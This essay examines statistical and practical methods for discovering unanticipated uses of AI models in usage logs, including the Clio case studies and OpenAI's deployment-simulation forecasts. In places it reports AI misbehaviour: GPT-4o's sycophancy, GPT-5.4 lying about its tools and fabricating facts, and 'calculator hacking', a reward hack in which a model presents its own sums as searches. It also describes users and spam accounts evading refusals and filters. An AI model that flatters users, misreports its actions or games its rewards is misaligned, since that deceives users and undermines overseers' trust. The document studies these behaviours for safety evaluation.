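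If 250,000 conversations contain no cases of a context, the upper limit on its rate is 3 / 250,000, or 1.2 per 100,000. At a million conversations a day, up to 12 a day could still belong to that context.

The search must be capable of finding the context. If it would find only 80% of cases, the limit rises to 1.5 per 100,000. Checking several contexts also raises the limit. If ten contexts have no matches, the analyst needs a limit of about 2.1 per 100,000 for each to be 95% confident in all ten limits together.

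The absence of a cluster is much weaker evidence. If an analyst knows only that no dialysis cluster of 50 or more appeared among 250,000 conversations, the upper limit on the share of dialysis conversations is about one in 4,000. This limit assumes that k-means would have put those conversations in their own cluster.

### How much use the sample missed

The rule of three works only for a context that somebody can name. To estimate how much use belongs to all the contexts missing from a sample, analysts can borrow a method that biologists use for species. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, asked what share of an animal population belongs to species that a random sample has missed. If the sample contains N animals and n₁ species appear exactly once, his answer is

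missing mass ≈ n₁ / N

Good credited the idea to Alan Turing, and statisticians call the method Good–Turing estimation. Turing had given him a simple argument for it, but according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Good later forgot the details.

When one conversation is removed from the sample, its context is missing from the rest only if that context appeared exactly once, which is true of n₁ of the N conversations. The next conversation from the same population should have a new context about as often, which is why n₁/N works as an estimate of that probability.

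Suppose a sample of 100,000 conversations contains 400 contexts that appear only once. The missing mass, which is the share of all conversations whose contexts don't appear in the sample, is about 400 / 100,000, or 0.4%. At a million conversations a day, that is about 4,000 conversations a day.

Good's method also corrects the shares of rare contexts that did appear. Contexts seen r times account for about (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ / N of all use, where nᵣ₊₁ is the number of contexts seen r + 1 times and N is the sample size. The 400 contexts seen once make up 0.4% of the sample, but their estimated share of all use is 2 × 160 / 100,000, or 0.32%. Adding the 0.4% estimated for unseen contexts brings the share of contexts seen at most once to about 0.72%. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that the plain sample share is more accurate for common contexts.

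The precision of the 0.4% depends on how cautious the analyst wants to be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which adapts Good–Turing estimation to arbitrary facts in a language model's training data, cites a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 100,000 conversations and 95% probability, this margin is 1.6 percentage points, four times the estimate. The guarantee has to cover extreme cases, so the margin is much wider than necessary for most samples. A standard large-sample approximation puts the standard error at √(n₁ + 2n₂) / N, or 0.027 points, which gives a range of about 0.35% to 0.45%. With hundreds of contexts seen once, the narrower range usually measures chance error better, but it doesn't account for mistakes in deciding which conversations share a context.

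### How many contexts the sample missed

A missing mass of 0.4% could consist of a few contexts or many thousands. Good mostly avoided estimating the number of unseen species. Anne Chao later derived a lower bound, now known as Chao1, and Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, review the work that followed. For a large sample, the number of unseen types n₀ satisfies

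n₀ ≥ n₁² / (2n₂)

The bound comes from comparing the chances of seeing a context zero, one or two times. If a context should appear λ times on average, those chances are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding them up over all contexts gives n₀, n₁ and n₂, the expected numbers of contexts seen zero, one and two times, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives n₁² ≤ n₀ × 2n₂. The two sides are equal only if all contexts are equally common, so the expected number of unseen contexts is higher than the bound when some contexts are rarer than others.

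In the example, the bound is 400² / (2 × 160), so at least 500 contexts are unseen. If there are exactly 500, each makes up about one conversation in 125,000 on average. The dialysis context is more than six times as common and has only a 0.7% chance of being absent from the sample. It probably appears there about five times, in a cluster about appliances.

No similar calculation can give an upper bound. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* explains that there might be a huge number of types so rare that no finite sample would detect them. Efron and Thisted (1976) faced the same problem when they estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but didn't use in his surviving works. Those works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice. Chao1 gives a lower bound of about 23,800 unused words, and Efron and Thisted's more elaborate method gives one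 of about 35,000. The two results are compatible because both are lower bounds.

An analyst may be more interested in how many new contexts a larger sample would reveal. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes a formula from 1956 by Good and Toulmin. If the extra sample is t times the size of the original, the expected number of new types is

t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …

In the example, another 10,000 conversations (t = 0.1) would reveal about 38 new contexts (40 − 1.6). The paper illustrates the formula with butterflies that the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped in Malaya over two years. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and the formula predicts about 75 new species from another two years of trapping.

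The formula breaks down once the extra sample is larger than the original. With t = 2, the fifteenth term for Corbet's butterflies would be 6 × 2¹⁵, or 196,608 species. An analyst with 100,000 conversations can therefore use the formula to decide whether to double the sample, but not whether to increase it to 1.24 million.

### What counts as one context

Biologists can usually agree on whether two butterflies belong to the same species. Contexts have no such natural boundaries, and the estimates depend heavily on where the analyst draws them. With invented counts for the same 100,000 conversations:

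| Contexts differ by | Seen once | Seen twice | Missing mass | Unseen contexts, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 40 | 20 | 0.04% | 40 |
| Task and stakes | 400 | 160 | 0.4% | 500 |
| Task, stakes, language and tools | 6,000 | 1,500 | 6% | 12,000 |

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) shows the same effect with data from wearable motion sensors. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh measure the share of use that falls in states with fewer than a chosen number of observations. They first divided 1,533 five-second recordings into 14 activities. Adding sensor tilt produced 44 states, and adding movement intensity produced 78. The share in poorly supported states rose with each refinement, although the recordings were the same.

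Pal and colleagues also report that about 95% of use falls in states with fewer than five observations, both in finely divided sensor data and in 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code. They see the match as evidence of a general pattern. But they divided the sensor data more finely for this comparison than in most of their analysis, and a different division would have given a different percentage. They also describe the method as Good–Turing estimation but calculate these results from plain sample shares, which assign zero to any state that never appeared. The 95% therefore covers states that were rare in the data and includes no estimate of unseen ones.

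For usage logs, the analyst should define what counts as a context before counting, and report the missing mass at two or three levels of detail. K-means clusters are unsuitable for this because they rarely contain only one conversation. Alternatively, a language model can compare each summary with a growing list of contexts and add a new entry when none fits.

Mistakes in that comparison affect the estimate. If the model wrongly creates 100 entries for conversations that belong to existing contexts, only 300 of the 400 contexts seen once are real. Correcting this lowers the estimated missing mass from 0.4% to 0.3%, and the estimated minimum number of unseen contexts from 500 to about 280. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has this problem when it applies n₁/N to short units of text. It groups the units by shared words, which can leave paraphrases separate, so it treats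 its estimates as upper bounds. The model can also wrongly match a new context to an old entry, which makes the missing mass look too small.

A person can check for false entries by reading the 400 summaries, which takes a few hours. Reading them also helps the search, because any of them may describe an unanticipated context.

### Repeat users and changing use

Good assumed a random sample. An analyst who draws conversations uniformly from a month's logs has a random sample of that month's conversations, even if some users return often. A panel that includes each member's full history doesn't meet Good's assumption, because one member's conversations tend to be alike.

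Suppose the 100,000 conversations come from such a panel, and in 120 of the 160 contexts seen twice, both conversations belong to the same person. Counting conversations makes those 120 contexts look more widespread than they are. Chao and Colwell describe a version of the bound that uses only whether each species was detected in each sampling unit. An analyst can apply it by treating each user as a unit and counting a context once per user. If the other counts stay the same, 520 contexts then have one user and 40 have two, and the minimum number of unseen contexts rises from 500 to 3,380.

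The estimate also applies only to the period the sample covers, because use changes with seasons and new features. The analyst can test the estimate by drawing two new samples of 10,000 conversations, one from the same month and one from the next. With a missing mass of 0.4%, each should contain about 40 conversations from contexts absent from the original sample, give or take 13. If the same month gives 41 and the next month gives 90, people have started using the system in new ways. If the same month also gives 90, the counting is probably wrong. Neither sample covers unlogged use.

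Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem with traffic situations. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) proposes classifying recorded test drives by their features to find missing scenarios and combinations of features. Testers might find that they have recorded roundabouts, snow and cyclists, but never all three together. The method can't list a feature that nobody defined, such as a mattress on the road. Testers could estimate how much driving falls in combinations they haven't recorded by counting those that appear once or twice, though they would face the same problem of deciding how finely to divide the combinations.

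### Targeted sampling

An analyst can often find a rare context with less work by searching where it is more common. Suppose a filter selects conversations about medical equipment. It keeps 80% of the dialysis conversations and 1% of all others. Among the conversations it keeps, the dialysis share is

(0.8 × 0.00005) / (0.8 × 0.00005 + 0.01 × 0.99995) ≈ 0.4%

This is about 80 times the original share of 0.005%. The increase depends mostly on the false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, the share would be 3.8%, and at 5% it would be 0.08%.

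The filter misses a fifth of the relevant conversations, so it has to screen about 1.55 million to have a 95% chance of collecting 50 about dialysis. It keeps about 15,600, and the analyst clusters only those. At 100 conversations per cluster, they form about 156 clusters, and the dialysis conversations, about 62 in total, are enough to make up most of one cluster.

Screening with a language model saves little money. At the prices in Clio's 2024 cost estimate, reading 1.55 million conversations would cost about $500, compared with about $560 to extract a facet from the 1.24 million in an unfiltered sample. A keyword or embedding search is much cheaper but more likely to miss unusual wording. Either method makes the dialysis conversations easier to separate from the rest.

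Targeted sampling for medical equipment, like any screening question, requires someone to think of medical equipment first. The method is more useful for discovery when the analyst can guess where new contexts will occur without having to guess what they are. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the company had tested this ability but knew it couldn't anticipate every risk, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had used a computer. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic did the same with conversations about politics and voting. When clusters looked suspicious, staff often ran Clio again to investigate them.

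An analyst can also use the developer's record of expected uses to decide where to look. If the record lists no tests in Tigrinya, or none in which the system can send email, the analyst can sample conversations with either feature and cluster them separately. Existing software can usually identify a language or a tool reliably, so the analyst can find these conversations without guessing their topics.

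### Stratified sampling

A filtered sample can reveal a context but doesn't show how common it is overall. Stratified sampling divides the whole log into groups, called strata, takes more conversations from the groups of interest, and reweights the results.

Suppose a log contains 10 million conversations, and users uploaded a photograph in 500,000 of them. These include all 500 conversations about dialysis, because people photograph the dialysis machine's display. A uniform sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about five dialysis conversations. If the analyst instead samples 50,000 conversations with photographs and 50,000 without, the sample would contain about 50.

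Those 50 are 0.05% of the combined sample, ten times the true share. Weighting each stratum by its share of the log corrects this:

(50 / 50,000) × 5% + (0 / 50,000) × 95% = 0.005%

The estimate is also more precise. Chance would typically move it by about 14% of its value, compared with 45% for the uniform sample.

The estimate becomes less reliable if some people type the alarm code instead of uploading a photograph. Each sampled conversation represents 10 in the log if it includes a photograph and 190 if it doesn't. A single sampled dialysis conversation without a photograph would raise the estimate from 0.005% to about 0.007%, and finding none wouldn't rule out several hundred in the log. Taking too few conversations from the strata that look uninteresting is therefore risky.

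Williams and colleagues propose a similar approach for rare failures but leave it to future work. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, so they suggest choosing conversations that make misbehaviour more likely and then correcting for that selection. They add that this still fails if a new model has abilities that old conversations don't elicit.

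### Outlier search

An analyst with no good guess about where to look can rank individual conversations by how unusual they are. A simple score is the distance from a conversation's embedding to its nearest neighbours. The five dialysis conversations resemble one another, so the distance to the single nearest neighbour would make them look ordinary. The distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour works better, because at least six of each one's ten nearest neighbours must come from other contexts.

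In a sample with 62 dialysis conversations, each one's tenth-nearest neighbour is probably another dialysis conversation, so the score no longer stands out. Clustering, however, has a reasonable chance of finding a group that large. Running both methods on the same sample therefore covers a wider range of group sizes than running either alone.

Reading the 1,000 most unusual summaries out of 100,000 would take one person about a day. A language model can first remove gibberish and group the remaining summaries by theme, so that three questions about dialysis, for example, appear together. These groups are far below any aggregation threshold, so only staff authorized to see individual records can do this work.

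Outlier search depends as much as clustering does on which facet of a conversation is summarized. If the summaries covered only the task, a dialysis alarm would look like an ordinary boiler fault. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) applies methods without predefined categories to driving data, where danger often shows up in the measurements as hard braking or a swerve. But a patient may ask about an alarm as calmly as someone with a broken washing machine, so an outlier ranking can miss the conversations with the highest stakes.

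## What usage analysis has revealed beyond prior expectations

Most of the detailed public accounts of a developer being surprised by its usage logs come from Anthropic. OpenAI has described one case, and in 2026 three outside groups studied Claude conversations. Some of the results contradicted earlier research but did not show that the developer had failed to foresee or test a use.

### Accounts that looked harmless one at a time

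Before Anthropic had Clio, its safety team had already identified keywords that spammers often use and built classifiers to recognise spam, according to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, an article based on interviews with the company's staff. In 2024, coordinated accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords nearly got past these tools. Their prompts seemed carefully worded to avoid the filters, and ordinary publishers ask for such keywords too.

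On Clio's map, the accounts' activity formed a cluster separate from the common uses of Claude, and the accounts were used for almost nothing else. This cluster prompted the investigation that ended with their removal.

Tamkin and colleagues describe two similar cases. In one, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit roleplay. Even one such conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company does not usually ban an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. In the other, heavy traffic from several accounts looked suspicious, and staff found that the accounts were reselling access to Claude.

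Grouping by meaning has an advantage over simple text matching, which would have missed the formats that several of these groups used. But Tamkin and colleagues don't compare Clio with other ways of linking accounts, such as looking for shared payment details or simultaneous sign-ups. Anthropic also expected spam but had lacked a way to recognise this version of it. The case is therefore better evidence that clustering helps to enforce known rules than that it finds unanticipated contexts.

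### Computer use

Anthropic's use of Clio after the October 2024 launch of computer use was more relevant to unanticipated contexts, because the company knew its tests of the new ability had gaps. Tamkin and colleagues report that the safety team used the results to refine its safeguards, better understand the possible harms, and act against accounts that broke the rules.

The Clio paper's account of the launch doesn't name any use that surprised anyone. Anthropic told Platformer that Clio was identifying capabilities that might not have been apparent in testing before the launch, but the article gives no example either. Anthropic also withheld all results from API traffic from the paper, so it may have found more than it published. The case shows that a developer thought the method worth using after a risky launch, but it shows little about what the method found.

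### The 2024 US elections

Anthropic published its approach to the elections in February 2024, and in May it extended its rules against campaigning and election interference to cover influence campaigns, voter targeting and impersonation. It also ran more than a dozen rounds of red-teaming with outside experts. In its account of that testing, Anthropic says it was concerned about harmful, outdated or inaccurate answers to well-meant questions, and about uses that break its rules.

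Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about US politics and voting to look for other uses, and published some of the results in *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024). In about two thirds of the election-related conversations, users asked Claude to explain political systems, policies or current events, or to analyse data such as voting patterns. In others, they asked for translations of election information or for teaching materials about democracy. Election-related activity was less than 0.5% of use across Anthropic's products and rose to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote.

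Most of the activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. The company took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, including warnings, but doesn't say how many began with a cluster. The published results mostly confirm what Anthropic had expected.

The clearest surprise of the election year was a news event, France's calling of snap elections in the summer of 2024. Claude's training data ended in April, so it couldn't give accurate information about their timing. Anthropic responded by stating the cut-off date in the model's instructions and in a banner shown to users. Anthropic doesn't credit Clio with identifying the problem, and anyone who knew the cut-off date could have predicted it on the day France announced the vote.

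### Personal advice and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The company's planned evaluations had generally looked good, as had an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users in the test had liked it. For two days staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday, April 27, they could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's instructions. They began restoring the previous version on Monday.

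OpenAI doesn't explain how it learned that deeply personal advice, which hadn't been a primary focus, had become more common over the past year. The company may have relied on some form of usage analysis, but it presents none in this account and doesn't mention clustering.

Clustering could easily have found that people were asking for relationship advice. Chatterji and colleagues attributed 1.9% of messages to relationships and personal reflection, and at that rate a sample of 100,000 would contain about 1,900. But a cluster called "relationship advice" would only have identified the topic. Somebody would still have had to read the new model's replies to discover that it flattered people who asked for such advice.

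OpenAI said personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch, and planned an early testing phase for users who volunteer.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported that roughly 6% of a random sample of one million Claude.ai conversations sought personal guidance. The researchers also compared how often Claude gave excessive praise or validation on different topics. By then, every large developer had reason to know that people used AI for personal guidance, so the study measured a known use in more detail.

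### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

The pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR began in February 2026. Anthropic already knew all three groups, helped them with the technical set-up and paid for the runs. The contract let Anthropic review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its confidential information, and accuracy. The groups had about 60 days to analyse their results, and Anthropic then requested some corrections to how they described its method. Anthropic has published the aggregate data from all three studies.

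| Group | Sample, April–May 2026 | Subject | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 249,834 Claude.ai conversations | What work people bring to Claude, who directs it and where it goes wrong | Full paper |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people's feelings relate to Claude's behaviour | Early results |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | How much time coding agents save | Early results |

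All the conversations came from consumer plans. METR's sample included days before and after the release of a new Claude model so that the group could compare the two periods.

The Stanford result that drew most attention was that 56% of the tasks Shao and colleagues could rate were consequential or high-stakes. Earlier research had suggested that people mainly give AI tasks for which nobody will hold them accountable. Anthropic writes in its summary that over half of Claude conversations involved delegating consequential tasks, but 34% of conversations contained no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is about 37% (0.66 × 56%).

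The definition of "consequential" is also broad, covering any task that affects people outside the user's team, is hard to undo, or matters a great deal inside an organisation. One example given to Claude was a client email that needs careful wording, so a polite letter to a landlord could probably qualify. To be classed as high-stakes, a task had to be irreversible or have major legal, financial or public effects, and 12% of rated tasks were in this class.

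The result is surprising mainly when compared with two earlier studies, one of which examined how authors delegate tasks when writing with AI. Neither study describes what Anthropic expected of Claude's users or what Anthropic had tested. The 56% figure comes from Claude sorting each conversation into one of four fixed levels or marking it as not applicable, not from clustering.

Shao and colleagues' more detailed results are more useful for finding gaps in tests. Legal and financial guidance had the highest stakes, with about 24% of its conversations in the top category. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences, so a test made of single legal questions would represent these longer conversations poorly.

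The results on teaching suggest another possible gap in testing. Claude taught the user something in 117,544 conversations, which made up 47% of the sample and 67% of the conversations in which the user was trying to learn. Only 15% of the teaching conversations concerned academic work, compared with 18% for health and lifestyle and 18% for software development. A developer that tested teaching only with school exercises would have missed most of this teaching. The researchers didn't compare their results with Anthropic's tests, so it is unknown whether Anthropic had tested it that way.

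Open-ended questions produced clusters that nobody had defined beforehand. Shao and colleagues asked what users did after something went wrong, which happened in about half of all conversations. Some users pasted in text from a link that Claude couldn't open, while others sent a terse command and left Claude to work out the fix. In one cluster, users tried to overcome a refusal by claiming urgency, authority or emotional need. These situations would make realistic tests, but the researchers don't present any of them as a discovery.

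In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These correlations don't show which side influenced the other, and they depend on Claude's judgement of people's feelings, which Anthropic hasn't validated. The researchers also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another much as they were in a separate study of internet browsing, which suggests that people's experience of chatbots is less unusual than one might think.

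METR has Claude estimate how long a task would have taken without AI and compares this with the time it took with AI. Preliminary results show that newer models save users more time. Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, but a correlation can be strong even if every estimate is double the true time. Neither METR nor Oxford was looking for untested uses, so even their finished papers may add little to the evidence on discovering them.

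### Agents and other companies

Logs from coding agents show how quickly one part of a deployment context can change. Citing an Anthropic study, the newsletter Latent Space reports that the longest stretches of independent work in Claude Code grew from about 25 minutes in September 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These stretches shortened when the number of users suddenly doubled, then lengthened again after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Tests designed around 25-minute runs would have stopped covering some users' work within four months. Analysts can detect this change from start and end times alone, without clustering.

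Anthropic also analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026, to learn what kind of work people were doing, who was doing it and whether it succeeded. Here Anthropic was examining in more detail a use it already knew well.

Agents also make it harder to tell who the user is. In an exploratory analysis of coding transcripts, METR (2026) notes that some people have one Claude Code session start others. A message logged as human may therefore have come from a model. METR checked 100 supposedly human messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes, but the check covered only one person's workflow. If such workflows spread, an analyst who clusters opening requests could unknowingly include many written by models.

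Outside Anthropic, most published studies were not designed to find anything unexpected. Google's researchers kept only the recreational image trends that the press or social media had already noticed, and Microsoft's sorted workplace prompts into categories chosen in advance. Ready Thoughts' *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know What a New AI Study* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a broader project, the AI Observatory. Its researchers, led from Stanford and MIT, combined seven datasets containing 24,521 conversations that users had agreed to share. The conversations involved 52 models, and roughly half had nothing to do with work. The data date from 2023 to 2025, so they reflect early chatbot use better than current use of agents.

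### How strong the evidence is

Only the elections case has a public record of what the developer feared and tested beforehand, and Anthropic names no surprising use that Clio found there. In the other cases, readers depend on the developer's own account of what it had expected. There is reasonable evidence, especially from the search-engine accounts, that clustering can show staff a pattern they had overlooked. None of the studies described here reports a case in which clusters revealed a whole context missing from a dated list of expected uses and tests.

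Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic hoped that other companies would adopt similar tools, which gave it a reason to present the successes. If a developer runs 40 searches and publishes only the three that found something, the method will look more reliable to readers than it is. They also won't learn about a context that was in the logs but was discovered only because someone complained. The 2026 pilot reduces this problem, because the outside groups were free to publish results that Anthropic disliked. But they couldn't read the conversations, and the published description of the pilot doesn't mention giving them a list of Anthropic's tests.

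A fair trial of clustering would start with a fixed list of expected uses and tests. One team would search a month of clustered logs for contexts missing from the list. A second team would spend the same number of hours searching that month's support tickets, user reports and press coverage, without seeing the clusters. Someone independent of both teams would then check whether the contexts were real and match up the two teams' findings.

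Suppose clustering finds 30 contexts and the other sources find 20, with 12 on both lists. Clustering has then added 18 contexts to those from the other sources, but missed 8. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. If the two searches are independent, the same method gives an estimated total of 30 × 20 / 12 = 50 contexts. The searches found 38 between them, so both missed about 12. The true number is probably higher, because common contexts are easier for both searches to find.

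The developer would still have to test the model in the 18 additional contexts. If it performed as well there as in familiar ones, the search would have improved the record of expected uses without uncovering a problem. For the result to be convincing, the developer would also have to commit in advance to publishing it, whatever it was.

### User reports, support tickets and journalism

User reports are most useful when something goes visibly wrong and the user minds. A Dungeons & Dragons player whose harmless question is refused may well write to support. Users often explain in the ticket what they were trying to do, which may not be clear from a log, and developers with many tickets can cluster them as they would logs. But the search-engine spammers had no reason to report themselves, and someone who gets a confident but wrong answer about a contract may not notice for months. Logs are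 clearly better for finding uses like these, where nobody involved has a reason to complain.

User feedback can even mislead developers. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the restraint on sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. User feedback therefore probably contributed to the problem, but it also helped expose it within days of the launch.

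Anthropic found a similar delay when it studied conversations that could undermine people's ability to make their own decisions. Users tended to rate these exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly if they seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations, in which such exchanges were rare but becoming more common. A developer that waited for complaints would have learned of them late, or not at all. However, the researchers already knew what to look for, because the loss of human agency is a common worry in writing about AI risk.

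Journalists can follow people after the conversation ends. In 2025 Kashmir Hill reported on people whose exchanges with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling", as her headline put it. Her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which set out to identify the resulting harms and compare the company's statements with its actions. A reporter can start with one person who is willing to talk, whereas an analyst may see a cluster only once it contains many similar conversations.

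Surveys can reveal how familiar users are with a task. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), engineers described much of their use of coding agents as work outside their usual tasks, often in unfamiliar code or technologies. A log may show only a request to repair a database query, and clustering by task would group a novice's request with an expert's. The novice is less likely to notice a wrong answer, so the stakes of the two requests may differ. Once a survey has shown that such users are common, an analyst can search the logs for signs of them, such as questions about basic terms during complicated work.

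## Turning a discovered context into a test of the next model

To make the next model safer in a newly discovered context, the developer needs a test. It can write new test items from the cluster's description, or replay real conversations to the new model and examine the replies. Written items can cover situations that haven't happened yet, while replayed conversations keep the odd wording, missing facts and earlier messages found in real use.

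### Writing items from a cluster

Clusters can supply many test prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, describes an evaluation with 3,600 tasks. A language model wrote the tasks, and Anthropic filtered them for realism. Of these, 3,170 (88%) were based on usage clusters from Clio and covered coding, writing, analysis and other everyday requests. The other 430 covered unusual topics, such as harmful requests about dangerous substances and tasks that let the model choose its own subject.

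Anthropic ran this evaluation as part of its research into model welfare, not as a safety test. It gave models two tasks at a time and asked them to complete the one they preferred. The example shows that a developer can turn clusters into thousands of realistic prompts, but it doesn't show that such prompts expose failures that older tests missed.

For another part of the welfare research, Anthropic turned clusters into simulated users. It used Clio to find when existing models expressed negative emotion on Claude.ai. They did so in 1.7% of conversations, and in 97% of those the model had failed at a task and the user had criticised it. Claude Opus 4.6 then played users of each type in 30 conversations with Mythos Preview, which generally showed no strong negative emotion. But a reaction that occurs in 5% of such conversations would have a 21% chance of never appearing in 30 of them.

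A developer could follow similar steps for the cluster of replies to eviction and debt notices. A language model would write requests that vary the user, language, tools and conversation length. Someone who knows housing law would then list what a good reply must do, such as mention the deadline and avoid admitting to arrears the tenant disputes.

Without guidance, a language model will probably write tidy requests that contain every relevant fact, so they read more like exam questions than a frightened tenant's message. Authorised staff can correct this by reading some real conversations from the cluster, and outsiders can look for similar ones in WildChat. The developer also has to keep the finished items out of the training data, or the next model may learn to pass them without getting better at other requests in the same context.

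### How deployment simulation works

In deployment simulation, real users have already written the test prompts. Williams and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
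4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes a grader for each, which is a prompt that tells a language model what to flag. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that misbehaviour.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real replies and compares the rates with the forecasts.

The new model writes only one reply to each conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

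The replay can include a context even if nobody has discovered or named it. If 2% of the sampled messages concern eviction or debt notices, about 2% of the replies will too. But a single overall rate can hide a context where failures are concentrated. After GPT-5.4's release, 207 of every 100,000 replies contained a lie about its tools. If all of those replies had come from a context that makes up 2% of use, about one reply in ten in that context would have contained such a lie. A developer can check for this by clustering the replayed conversations and calculating a rate for each cluster.

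The graders also have to check for the right failure. The study's 20 categories include hate, harassment and fabricated facts, but none covers a letter that gives away a tenant's legal position. To test the eviction context, the developer could replay only conversations from that cluster and write a grader based on the housing expert's criteria.

### What the study forecast

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding business plans, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The team forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of the last three models, 60 forecasts in all. Eleven kinds were disallowed content, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished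 a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. OpenAI calls those for GPT-5.4 pre-registered, although the final versions came too late to inform the release. The team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so they couldn't have influenced the forecasts.

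According to OpenAI, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 15 per 100,000 might correspond to a true rate of 10. This selection of forecasts for GPT-5.4 from the paper shows how much the errors varied:

| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
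| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The study's most favourable result covers only the 13 cases in which disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), against seven (54%) for a test set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Three of the test set's six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of its prompts, so it showed no change in either direction. In the other ten cases, simulation was right nine times and the test set seven times. Much of simulation's advantage therefore comes from cases where only simulation indicated a direction, which is useful but doesn't show that it is much better when both methods indicate one. With smaller changes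 included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the test set in 16.

### Compared with assuming no change

A developer could also forecast that every rate will stay the same. To compare this with simulation, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a penalty:

penalty = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked after release, and K is how many of them the grader flagged. The penalty is lowest when p equals K/N.

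For GPT-5.4, simulation had a lower penalty than assuming unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so the study found no overall advantage. The average depends mostly on a few common misbehaviours. Simulation's penalty was much lower for lying about tools and much higher for fabricated facts. These two differences almost cancel out, and its higher penalty for calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

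An earlier version of this comparison slightly favoured simulation. The team later found that it had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. The team published the correction, although doing so weakened the case for its own method.

Simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much. Trusting simulation only when it forecasts a large change wouldn't solve this, because it can get the direction wrong. It forecast that calculator hacking would fall to less than a sixth of its previous rate, and the rate more than tripled.

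### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a model's habit of doing sums in the browser tool and presenting them as searches. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. For example, if a user asks for the total cost of a kitchen, the total may be correct, but the user could think it comes from a source.

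The study found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is its best evidence that replay can reveal a new behaviour, because the new model produced the behaviour in response to conversations that an older model had answered differently. But the team already knew about calculator hacking when it ran this check, and it had no second case to try because it knew of no other new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

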